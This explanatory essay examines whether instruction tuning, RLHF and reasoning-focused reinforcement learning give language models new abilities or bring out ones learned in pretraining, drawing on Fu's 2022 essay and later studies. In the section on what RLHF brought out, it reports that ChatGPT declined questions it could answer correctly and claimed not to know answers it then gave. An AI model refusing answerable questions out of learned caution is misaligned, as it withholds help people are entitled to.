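# Yao Fu on instruction tuning, RLHF and the "alignment tax"

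## What did Yao Fu claim about where ChatGPT's abilities come from?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. The first stage uses far more text and computing power than the others and produces a model that can continue almost any piece of writing. In the later stages, developers teach the model to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people like. Researchers disagree about whether these later stages give the model new abilities or mostly bring out abilities it already has. The later stages may also make the model worse at some things.

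Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) released an essay, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, on 11 December 2022, within two weeks of ChatGPT's debut. They wanted to give open-source developers a roadmap for reproducing GPT-3.5, the family of models that included ChatGPT. They compared the abilities of each model OpenAI had released since 2020 with those of earlier models, and tried to trace every new ability to a change in training. They concluded that the models already had these abilities before OpenAI tuned them to interact with people, and that the tuning reduced their performance somewhat.

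Yao Fu, the lead author, earned degrees at Peking University and Columbia before working with Mirella Lapata as a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh from 2020 to 2024. Fu's personal website lists research on complex reasoning, long inputs and efficient deployment. Fu did the work for the essay at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle.

### Training stages and prompts

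In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A question typed into it may therefore produce an answer or more questions like it.

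Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good answers. Fu and colleagues use the term for two different procedures, which is a frequent source of confusion. In the supervised version, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written or picked out. The other version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. It has three steps:

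1. Hired labelers write model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers tune GPT-3 on them. This is ordinary supervised tuning.
2. Labelers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer.
3. The tuned model answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the tuned model towards higher scores.

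So a model that has gone through RLHF in this way has also gone through supervised tuning.

The remaining terms concern how people use a finished model. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. In-context learning means that the prompt also contains worked examples, and the model does the new case by following them. Its weights do not change. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints an illustration from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Here is the zero-shot form:

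```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

And here is the same prompt with one example:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

A few-shot prompt adds more lines like the sea otter one, typically 10 to 100 in OpenAI's tests. These examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, according to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Much of Fu's argument depends on distinguishing zero-shot from few-shot prompts, because a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

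### The family tree

OpenAI's model names are easy to confuse, so the table lists the training Fu and colleagues thought each model had received and what they thought the model gained and lost from it.

| Model | Training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (the original GPT-3, 2020) | Pretraining | Fluent text, world knowledge, in-context learning | – |
| davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 | Supervised instruction tuning | Following instructions, coping with unfamiliar tasks | – |
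| code-davinci-002 (spring or summer 2022) | Text and code, then probably instructions | Much better code, step-by-step reasoning | – |
| text-davinci-002 (May–June 2022) | Supervised instruction tuning of code-davinci-002 | Better zero-shot answers | Some in-context learning, some reasoning |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | RLHF | More detailed answers, still better zero-shot answers, part of the lost in-context learning | Still behind code-davinci-002 at in-context learning |
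| ChatGPT (November 2022) | RLHF on dialogue | Keeping track of a conversation, declining questions it cannot answer | Nearly all in-context learning |

The instruction branch in the table's second row and a code branch both lead away from davinci. The code branch began with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI tuned on public code from GitHub. In OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021), Codex solved 28.8% of a set of small programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. Fu and colleagues thought the branches met in code-davinci-002. They judged that, despite its name, it was probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language too. It was also one of the first two models in the series that were good at chain-of-thought, which is writing out intermediate steps before an answer. Fu and colleagues tentatively attributed this ability to training on code.

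Fu and colleagues thought it highly likely that code-davinci-002 started from a different model than davinci, so the tree does not show one set of weights trained continuously from 2020 to 2022. Code-davinci-002 could take in 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for davinci, and that limit is hard to raise after a model of this type has been trained. Its training data also ran to 2021. This fits a report by AIwire (2022) that OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a series trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

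The authors also correctly said that text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised tuning, not RLHF. OpenAI had tuned it on answers that people had written and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, the top mark. In late 2022 many people assumed it was an RLHF model because OpenAI sold it under the InstructGPT label. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a public correction by someone who had spent months explaining the model's odd behaviour as an effect of RLHF.

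However, a reader commenting on that post relayed an answer from Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team. Leike said the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 would have learned RLHF behaviors indirectly from their outputs. Fu and colleagues inferred the effects of RLHF by comparing text-davinci-002 with its successors, and that difference would then be less clear than it appears in the table.

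### Unlocking, and the price of it

From the tree the authors drew two general claims about instruction tuning, and they meant both to cover the supervised version and RLHF alike.

Yao Fu and colleagues' first claim was that tuning "does not inject new abilities into the model". They wrote that code-davinci-002 already had all the abilities, and that later tuning unlocked or elicited them. Their main reason was that tuning uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. But they thought that pretraining on code may well have injected the ability to do complex reasoning. A month later, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) repeated the idea that tuning elicits existing abilities, and described training a base model and then instruction tuning it as the field's standard recipe.

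The second claim is that OpenAI's tuning made the models "trade performance for alignment with humans". Alignment here means modest things such as answering a question without needing examples, or staying polite and impartial. OpenAI had called this loss of performance an alignment tax. Fu and colleagues thought it unlikely that OpenAI had given up in-context learning on purpose, and considered its loss a side effect.

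Fu and colleagues used OpenAI's term "alignment tax" somewhat more broadly than OpenAI did. Ouyang and colleagues used it for GPT-3's lower scores after RLHF on certain public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They also reported that mixing some ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these declines. The essay extends the term to supervised tuning, and the main loss it describes is in in-context learning. Fu and colleagues suggest that mixing in pretraining updates, rather than RLHF itself, explains why text-davinci-003 recovered some of what text-davinci-002 had lost.

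Either claim could be true without the other. Tuning might add no abilities and weaken none, or it might add many and weaken others.

### Was code-davinci-002 a base model?

The essay describes its most important model, code-davinci-002, in two incompatible ways. In one place Fu and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, call it "the base model" and say text-davinci-002 was made by fine-tuning it. Elsewhere they write that code-davinci-002 was very likely trained on text and code and "then tuned on instructions", which their summary table repeats. These descriptions conflict because a base model is normally one without instruction tuning. OpenAI uses the term this way on its page for *davinci-002*, a later model with a similar name, where it says GPT base models "are not trained with instruction following".

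Fu and colleagues based the case for instruction tuning on how the models behaved. The older code model, code-cushman-001, could reason but was poor at plain text, while the older instruction model, text-davinci-001, was good at plain text but poor at reasoning. Since code-davinci-002 could do both, they supposed that OpenAI had combined the two kinds of training. This is fairly weak evidence, because a newer and larger model pretrained on text and code would also be good at reasoning and plain text, and they themselves suspected that OpenAI had started from a newer and larger model.

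OpenAI's documentation of the time, its "model index for researchers", suggests that code-davinci-002 was a base model. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites the index as it stood in January 2023 and gives the line of descent as code-davinci-002, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003. Fu later took the same view. In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) cite the index when they call code-davinci-002 the base model of the GPT-3.5 family. Their results label it "Base", which they define as the checkpoint after pretraining, and label text-davinci-002 as supervised and text-davinci-003 as RLHF. Peng and Khot also co-authored that paper.

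Whether code-davinci-002 had already been instruction-tuned matters for both claims. If it had, the fact that it had all the abilities would be weak evidence about whether tuning adds any, and the losses in text-davinci-002 would come from further tuning. If it was a base model, comparing it with text-davinci-002 is a proper before-and-after test of tuning. That reading suits Fu's argument better, but it requires rejecting the essay's statement that instruction-following in both models is a direct product of instruction tuning, which can't be true of code-davinci-002 if it was never tuned on instructions.

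### What RLHF brought out

Fu and colleagues name four behaviours that they thought RLHF had triggered in the newest models.

- Longer answers. text-davinci-003 wrote more than text-davinci-002, and ChatGPT so much more that users had to ask for a single sentence if they wanted one.
- Balanced answers on matters where people's interests conflict, such as politics.
- Refusals of improper questions, which they attributed partly to a separate content filter and partly to the model.
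- Refusals of questions beyond the model's knowledge, for instance about events after its training data ended.

The first and third claims match OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT. The company attributed the wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and confirmed that it used a separate moderation system alongside the model.

Fu and colleagues called the fourth ability the most amazing part of RLHF, because OpenAI had set out to make the model's answers safe and agreeable and had apparently also taught it to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't. But according to OpenAI's announcement, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It could also claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. So ChatGPT's refusals matched the limits of its knowledge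 only loosely, and some were probably just a learned habit of caution.

Fu and his co-authors also credited RLHF with ChatGPT's ability to hold a conversation. That attribution is shaky because the skill could have come from an earlier supervised step. According to the same announcement, OpenAI began by tuning the model on conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, and only then used reinforcement learning.

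### How sure the authors were

Fu and colleagues were open about how much of this was guesswork. At the time, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were less than a month old, and ChatGPT was not available through OpenAI's API, so it was hard to test on standard benchmarks. They said their comparisons of the newest models rested on the "collective experiences of the community" and were not statistically strict. For example, their remark that ChatGPT had lost nearly all its in-context learning ability reflects an impression that examples in the prompt influenced it less than they influenced text-davinci-003.

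In a Q&A at the end of the essay, the authors grade four of their claims by strength of evidence. A "conclusion" has many pieces of evidence behind it, a "hypothesis" has positive evidence that is not strong enough, and an "educated guess" has no hard evidence but some signs in its favour. The authors grade only one claim as a conclusion, which is that models learn to handle unfamiliar tasks when developers tune them on enough different instructions. They count at least four papers that support it. They call it a hypothesis that reasoning comes from code, though one they "tend to believe", and an educated guess that GPT-3.5 grew from a larger base model than GPT-3.

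Fu and his co-authors call the unlocking claim a "strong hypothesis", one they found "hard not to believe". The only reason they give alongside that label is the small size of the tuning data. *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* (2022), the Chinese version they finished a week later, calls the claim a "strong assumption", which is perhaps more accurate. They give the alignment tax no such label, although they state it flatly in the body of the essay and again in its closing paragraphs.

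## Does the small amount of tuning data show that the abilities were already there?

Fu and colleagues asked whether even the original GPT-3 already had the abilities of its successors. This mattered to developers outside OpenAI because Meta had released OPT, an open imitation of GPT-3. If GPT-3 had these abilities without showing them, OPT should have them too, and developers could bring them out with some fairly cheap tuning.

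### What a small dataset can teach

The argument for unlocking is based mainly on two figures. OpenAI reported only 77,000 items of instruction data for InstructGPT, and Google instruction-tuned PaLM to make Flan-PaLM with 0.4% of the computing power it had used for pretraining. Fu and colleagues concluded that the ability to follow instructions "may already be in the base model". They thought code might have injected the ability to reason, partly because the code dataset was large. OpenAI's Codex paper reported 159 gigabytes of code, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's training data.

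OpenAI had made the same argument almost eleven months earlier, though more cautiously than the essay. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it wrote that "one way of thinking" about RLHF is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users could not easily bring out with prompts. It reasoned that RLHF had a limited ability to teach the model anything new because the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

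The essay counts tuning data in examples and pretraining data in tokens, so comparing them requires converting examples to tokens. If each example is 500 tokens long, 77,000 examples make about 39 million tokens, or roughly 1/8,000 of GPT-3's 300 billion. People wrote less text than this for the model to imitate, because only the 13,000 or so prompts in the supervised step came with written answers. At 500 tokens each, those examples make 6.5 million tokens, about 1/46,000 of the pretraining data.

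The small amount of tuning data is good evidence that GPT-3's factual knowledge came from pretraining. Thirty-nine million tokens can hold only a tiny share of the facts GPT-3 can produce about history or chemistry, so nearly all of them must come from pretraining. The amount of data is weaker evidence about where skills came from. The rules of long division fit on a page, and a child who can already multiply and subtract can use them to divide numbers of any length. A small dataset could likewise teach a model a short, valuable procedure that uses abilities it already has. Counting tokens can't settle whether this is unlocking an ability or injecting one, which is partly a question of wording.

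The source of the tuning data may be better evidence than its amount. In a June review of instruction tuning, Fu (2023) praised Self-Instruct, a method in which a model generates its own tuning examples. Fu pointed out that the method can start from any pretrained model, including one without alignment training, and thought it reproduced OpenAI's path from davinci to text-davinci-001. If a base model can write the examples for its own tuning, the tuning can hardly be adding much outside knowledge. In the same review, Fu called zero-shot ability a side effect of InstructGPT, whose goal was alignment.

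The data-size argument has also weakened since 2022, because developers now tune on far more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two recent open models. SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 37.5 billion for post-training, the usual name for all the tuning that follows. Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion and 45 billion. The post-training data was therefore about 0.5% and 0.8% of the size of the pretraining data. Both figures are still far below the share of code in PaLM's training data, at least 5%, which Fu and colleagues counted as enough to inject an ability. But 45 billion tokens is 15% of the amount used to pretrain GPT-3, and can contain a great many facts.

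### How few examples are enough?

Fu and colleagues reasoned from the amount of data that OpenAI happened to use. In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how little data would be enough. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They picked 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The set came to about 750,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the estimate for InstructGPT.

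The LIMA paper tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, including those of a tabloid, a tax form and a helpful assistant, and tuning makes it keep to the assistant's style.

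This matches Fu's claim about the source of a model's capabilities, but it goes further in treating format as the only thing that tuning teaches. Fu and colleagues thought tuning also pushed models towards different sets of skills and damaged some of them. Zhou and colleagues also inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough, whereas Fu and colleagues had credited a model's success on unfamiliar tasks to tuning on a large number of different instructions. After tuning on 1,000 examples, LIMA gave answers that met the requirements for 16 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set. That is a small sample, and the team graded it themselves.

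In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003). *MetaAI*, a hostile post on LessWrong, objects that these figures combine ties with wins. A tie meant only that the worker found neither answer significantly better. The table shows the post's full breakdown of wins, ties and losses, and its estimate of how LIMA would do if workers always had to choose.

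| Opponent | LIMA better | Tie | LIMA worse | Estimated LIMA share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |

The post's author estimated the last column by assuming that preferences follow a bell curve, with ties in a band around the middle, and dividing the ties accordingly. Discarding the ties instead lowers LIMA's share against GPT-4 to 24% and slightly raises its share against DaVinci003, to 56%.

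LIMA clearly lost to GPT-4 and Claude and narrowly beat DaVinci003, but each of those models started from a different base model from LIMA's, so the comparisons can't separate good tuning from good pretraining. Alpaca is the fair comparison because the LIMA team made it from the same LLaMA model, using 52,000 examples. Workers still preferred LIMA about twice as often as they preferred Alpaca.

Some smaller results in *LIMA* are more persuasive evidence of unlocking. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. They also tried adding six examples with complex layouts, such as a product page with set headings. Afterwards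 the model could write a marketing plan with all the requested parts. None of its examples was a marketing plan, so it is unlikely to have learned what one is from those six.

### Where the tuned text differs

If tuning mostly changes style, the change should be visible in the words a model chooses. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving a question to Llama-2-chat, a tuned model, and recording its answer, taking the most probable token at every step. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model, Llama 2, the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

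Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens mostly conveyed manner or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts usually ranked first in both models. The models also agreed more later in an answer. Lin and colleagues found large shifts in a similarly small share of tokens, 5% to 7%, in three pairs of models. In two of those pairs, the tuned model had gone through supervised tuning only.

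This is the most direct evidence that the knowledge in a tuned model's answers comes from pretraining. But the method favors the base model, because at every step it continues text that the tuned model has already started well. A few tokens can also change an answer substantially. In an answer of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and a single "cannot" near the beginning turns an answer into a refusal. In a mathematical solution, one token might determine the method.

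Lin and colleagues therefore also tried doing without tuning. Their method, URIAL, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts about 1,000 tokens of text before every question, consisting of a description of a good assistant and three sample answers. They had OpenAI's models grade the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
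|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Llama 2 7B scored only 2.90 with a bare template and no examples. URIAL changes no weights, so it can't have injected anything into the model in Fu's sense. For chat at least, this result supports Fu better than any count of training data. But the graders mostly rewarded good chat, and Lin and colleagues noted that the open models remained weak at mathematics and code, with or without URIAL.

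### Tasks with right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tuning on exactly such tasks. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that need several steps. If format were all that mattered, scores should level off after a few hundred examples. Instead they kept rising along a power law, in which accuracy is proportional to the number of examples raised to a fixed power. Each doubling of the data then multiplies accuracy by the same factor. (Such a law has to fail eventually, because accuracy stops at 100%.)

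To see what was improving, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew.

They also tuned Llama 3 8B once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the comparison prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24%. This shows that a judge can prefer wrong answers, which supports another complaint in the LessWrong post, that Zhou and colleagues had relied on preferences and run no standard benchmarks.

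Raghavendra and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to the short procedure described above. They collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and wrote questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model answered 34% correctly. A version tuned on about 2,700 older questions to recall an event and then reason from it answered 71% correctly. The tuning data held nothing about the new events, so the model had apparently got better at using facts in general.

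These results are strong evidence against the idea that tuning teaches only format. They are weaker evidence against Fu's view, because scores would also rise with more examples if tuning gradually unlocked existing abilities. Models that were better at a task before tuning were also better after it, which suggests that pretraining still determined much of the result. All of this tuning was supervised, so the results are not direct evidence about RLHF. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that much of what alignment changes is superficial but changes to reasoning may be less so.

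### Counting the bits

Part of the trouble is that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both words with a quantity called task complexity. A task, for them, is a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the answers. They define two lengths:

```
C(T, δ)      length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T
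C(T, δ | θ)  the same, if the program can also use a model with weights θ
```

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. If it could call a pretrained model, it might be very short. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks, the program is long without a pretrained model and short with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score and leave readers to judge what counts as short.

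No method can compute the shortest program in general, so they searched for short ones, which gives an upper limit on its length. Some of their programs contained a prompt, others examples for tuning the model, and others a small set of extra weights. They counted the bits in the script and its data, using the model to compress any text, but did not count the model or standard software libraries.

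The programs could be very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. But the models needed programs of a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores on following checkable instructions, such as writing only in lowercase.

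Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples would bring a model to its best performance. The new definition doesn't require this, because it includes a target score, and a model may need very little information to reach a good score but much more to gain the last few points. They found this pattern with Olmo 3 32B, which reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, the size of one photograph, and barely improved with much larger ones. They also reply to Chen and colleagues (2025), who counted as superficial only what a model can do after its output layer is retrained, and found that mathematics needs more than that. In the new measurements, retraining that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so it is a poor test of how little information a model needs.

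The definition is an improvement, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. A short program could contain a useful procedure that the model lacked, just as instructions for long division can fit on a page. The count also excludes the work of finding the program, which may involve training on a large dataset first. Nobody can estimate how long a program would have to be without a model, so the information in the model remains unmeasured.

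Vergara-Browne and colleagues then ran the same search on models that had finished post-training. With only pretraining, Olmo 3 7B had needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, anything beyond roughly one kilobyte made almost no difference. Post-training had unlocked the ability in a fairly literal sense, though its data included examples made for both of the main tests, which probably explains some of the drop.

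The best GSM8K score that any program got from SmolLM3 also rose, from 58.4% after pretraining to 82.8% after post-training. Some of the gain may come from a middle stage of training on 3.2 trillion tokens, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues count as neither pretraining nor post-training. A better search might also have found a higher score for the pretrained model. Unless these two factors explain the whole gain, post-training added something that pretraining had not supplied.

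## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning unlock abilities or add them?

Fu and colleagues made an exception for reasoning, which they thought training on code had probably added. They based this on which models could reason in chains of thought. The original GPT-3 wasn't trained on code and couldn't. Text-davinci-001, which had instruction tuning but presumably no training on code, reasoned badly this way, sometimes worse than the much smaller code-cushman-001. PaLM had code in its pretraining data and could reason in chains of thought. In HELM, a large evaluation run at Stanford, models trained on code also did well at reasoning in ordinary language.

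They acknowledged that these were correlations, with no hard evidence that code was the cause. The models also differed in other ways (PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3). To separate the effects of code and instruction tuning, they proposed comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 and Flan-T5, two Google models of about the same size. Nobody had done this at the time, and T5's different architecture would have made the result harder to interpret.

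The essay also described GPT-3.5's limits. The model could sketch a proof but not carry out a strict one, and ChatGPT kept telling Fu that 3599 was prime while agreeing that it equals 59 × 61. Developers have since made models far better at mathematics, largely with a kind of reinforcement learning that the essay did not discuss.

### Rewards from an answer key

RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model of RLHF with an automatic check. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a math problem matches the answer key, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The model generates its own solutions rather than imitating ones written for it, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

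Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will get at least one of eight answers right about 15% of the time, which is often enough to learn from, but a model that solves it once in a million tries will almost never get one right. GRPO therefore has to build on things the model already does occasionally. This is a better reason than the size of the dataset to expect it to unlock abilities rather than add them.

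### What a model can do in 256 tries

Researchers measure what a model does now and then with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, then:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p = 2% and k = 256, this is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of the possible sets of k answers drawn from those n would contain at least one correct answer.

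| Chance of success per try | 8 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 99.4% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.3% | 1% |

It is hard to define when an ability is "already there" in a base model. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try looks incapable after 8 tries and fairly capable after 1,024. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede that even tokens picked at random would form a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. They reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number to run. That is reasonable, but it makes having an ability depend on the number of tries allowed. Success within 1,024 tries also matters little to users without an answer key, because they can't tell which answer is right.

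### Where the base model overtakes

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024, a hard American competition.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

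A model can improve on single attempts and still solve fewer problems when given many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems in one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is about 99%. If training makes it solve 60 of them every time and the other 40 never, its pass@1 rises to 60% and its pass@256 falls to 60%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base models and stayed within their limits. They found the same pattern in code and in problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already been through instruction tuning or similar training, so those results are weaker evidence about base models. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a later and much smaller test on Qwen3-14B,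 calls its result decisive, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, a difference of one problem.

One result in the study by Yue and colleagues counts against Fu. They tested a Qwen model that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that much stronger model's long solutions. It clearly beat its base model even when both had many tries. Distillation is a form of supervised tuning, which Fu and colleagues had also said adds no new abilities. They may still have been right about text-davinci-002, since OpenAI did not tune it on long solutions from a far better reasoning model.

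### Rewards by coin flip

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing habits, a bad reward might work nearly as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only wrong answers by 24.1. But Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly gained little from the bad rewards or got worse.

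Much of the gain came from writing Python more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and wrote the output itself. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with Python and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used Python in over 90% of its answers. This is a clear case of unlocking, because Shao and colleagues also raised the score to 64.4% without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

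They suspect that the model saw many solutions of this kind in pretraining, which would give some support to Fu's hypothesis about code. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote Python in 92.2% of its answers and scored lower on those (39.9%) than on its answers without Python (61.5%).

Random rewards push any answer down as often as up, so it is less clear why they should favour a good habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token at 2% gets no push beyond 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Training would then favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When they removed clipping, results varied by chance from run to run.

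*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives two rival explanations and leaves the question open. One is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model, because fewer of its answers are wrong. The other is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so some of what training unlocked may have been remembered answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, the weak and random rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

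Memory can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also got gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. When both versions trained on the same answers from the later version, with the same random rewards, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that the later version already had something useful that training could bring out.

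Mao and colleagues call this *reachability*, the performance a model can reach with a given kind and amount of further training. Two other OLMo versions both scored 3.5% before training. With rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A test of current performance would not have shown this difference. But reachability alone can't settle the dispute, since anything a model learns from training was reachable by definition. Reachability under random rewards is more informative because those rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

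### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a try as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It compares the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning.

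When they scored only the answers, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they scored the reasoning too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

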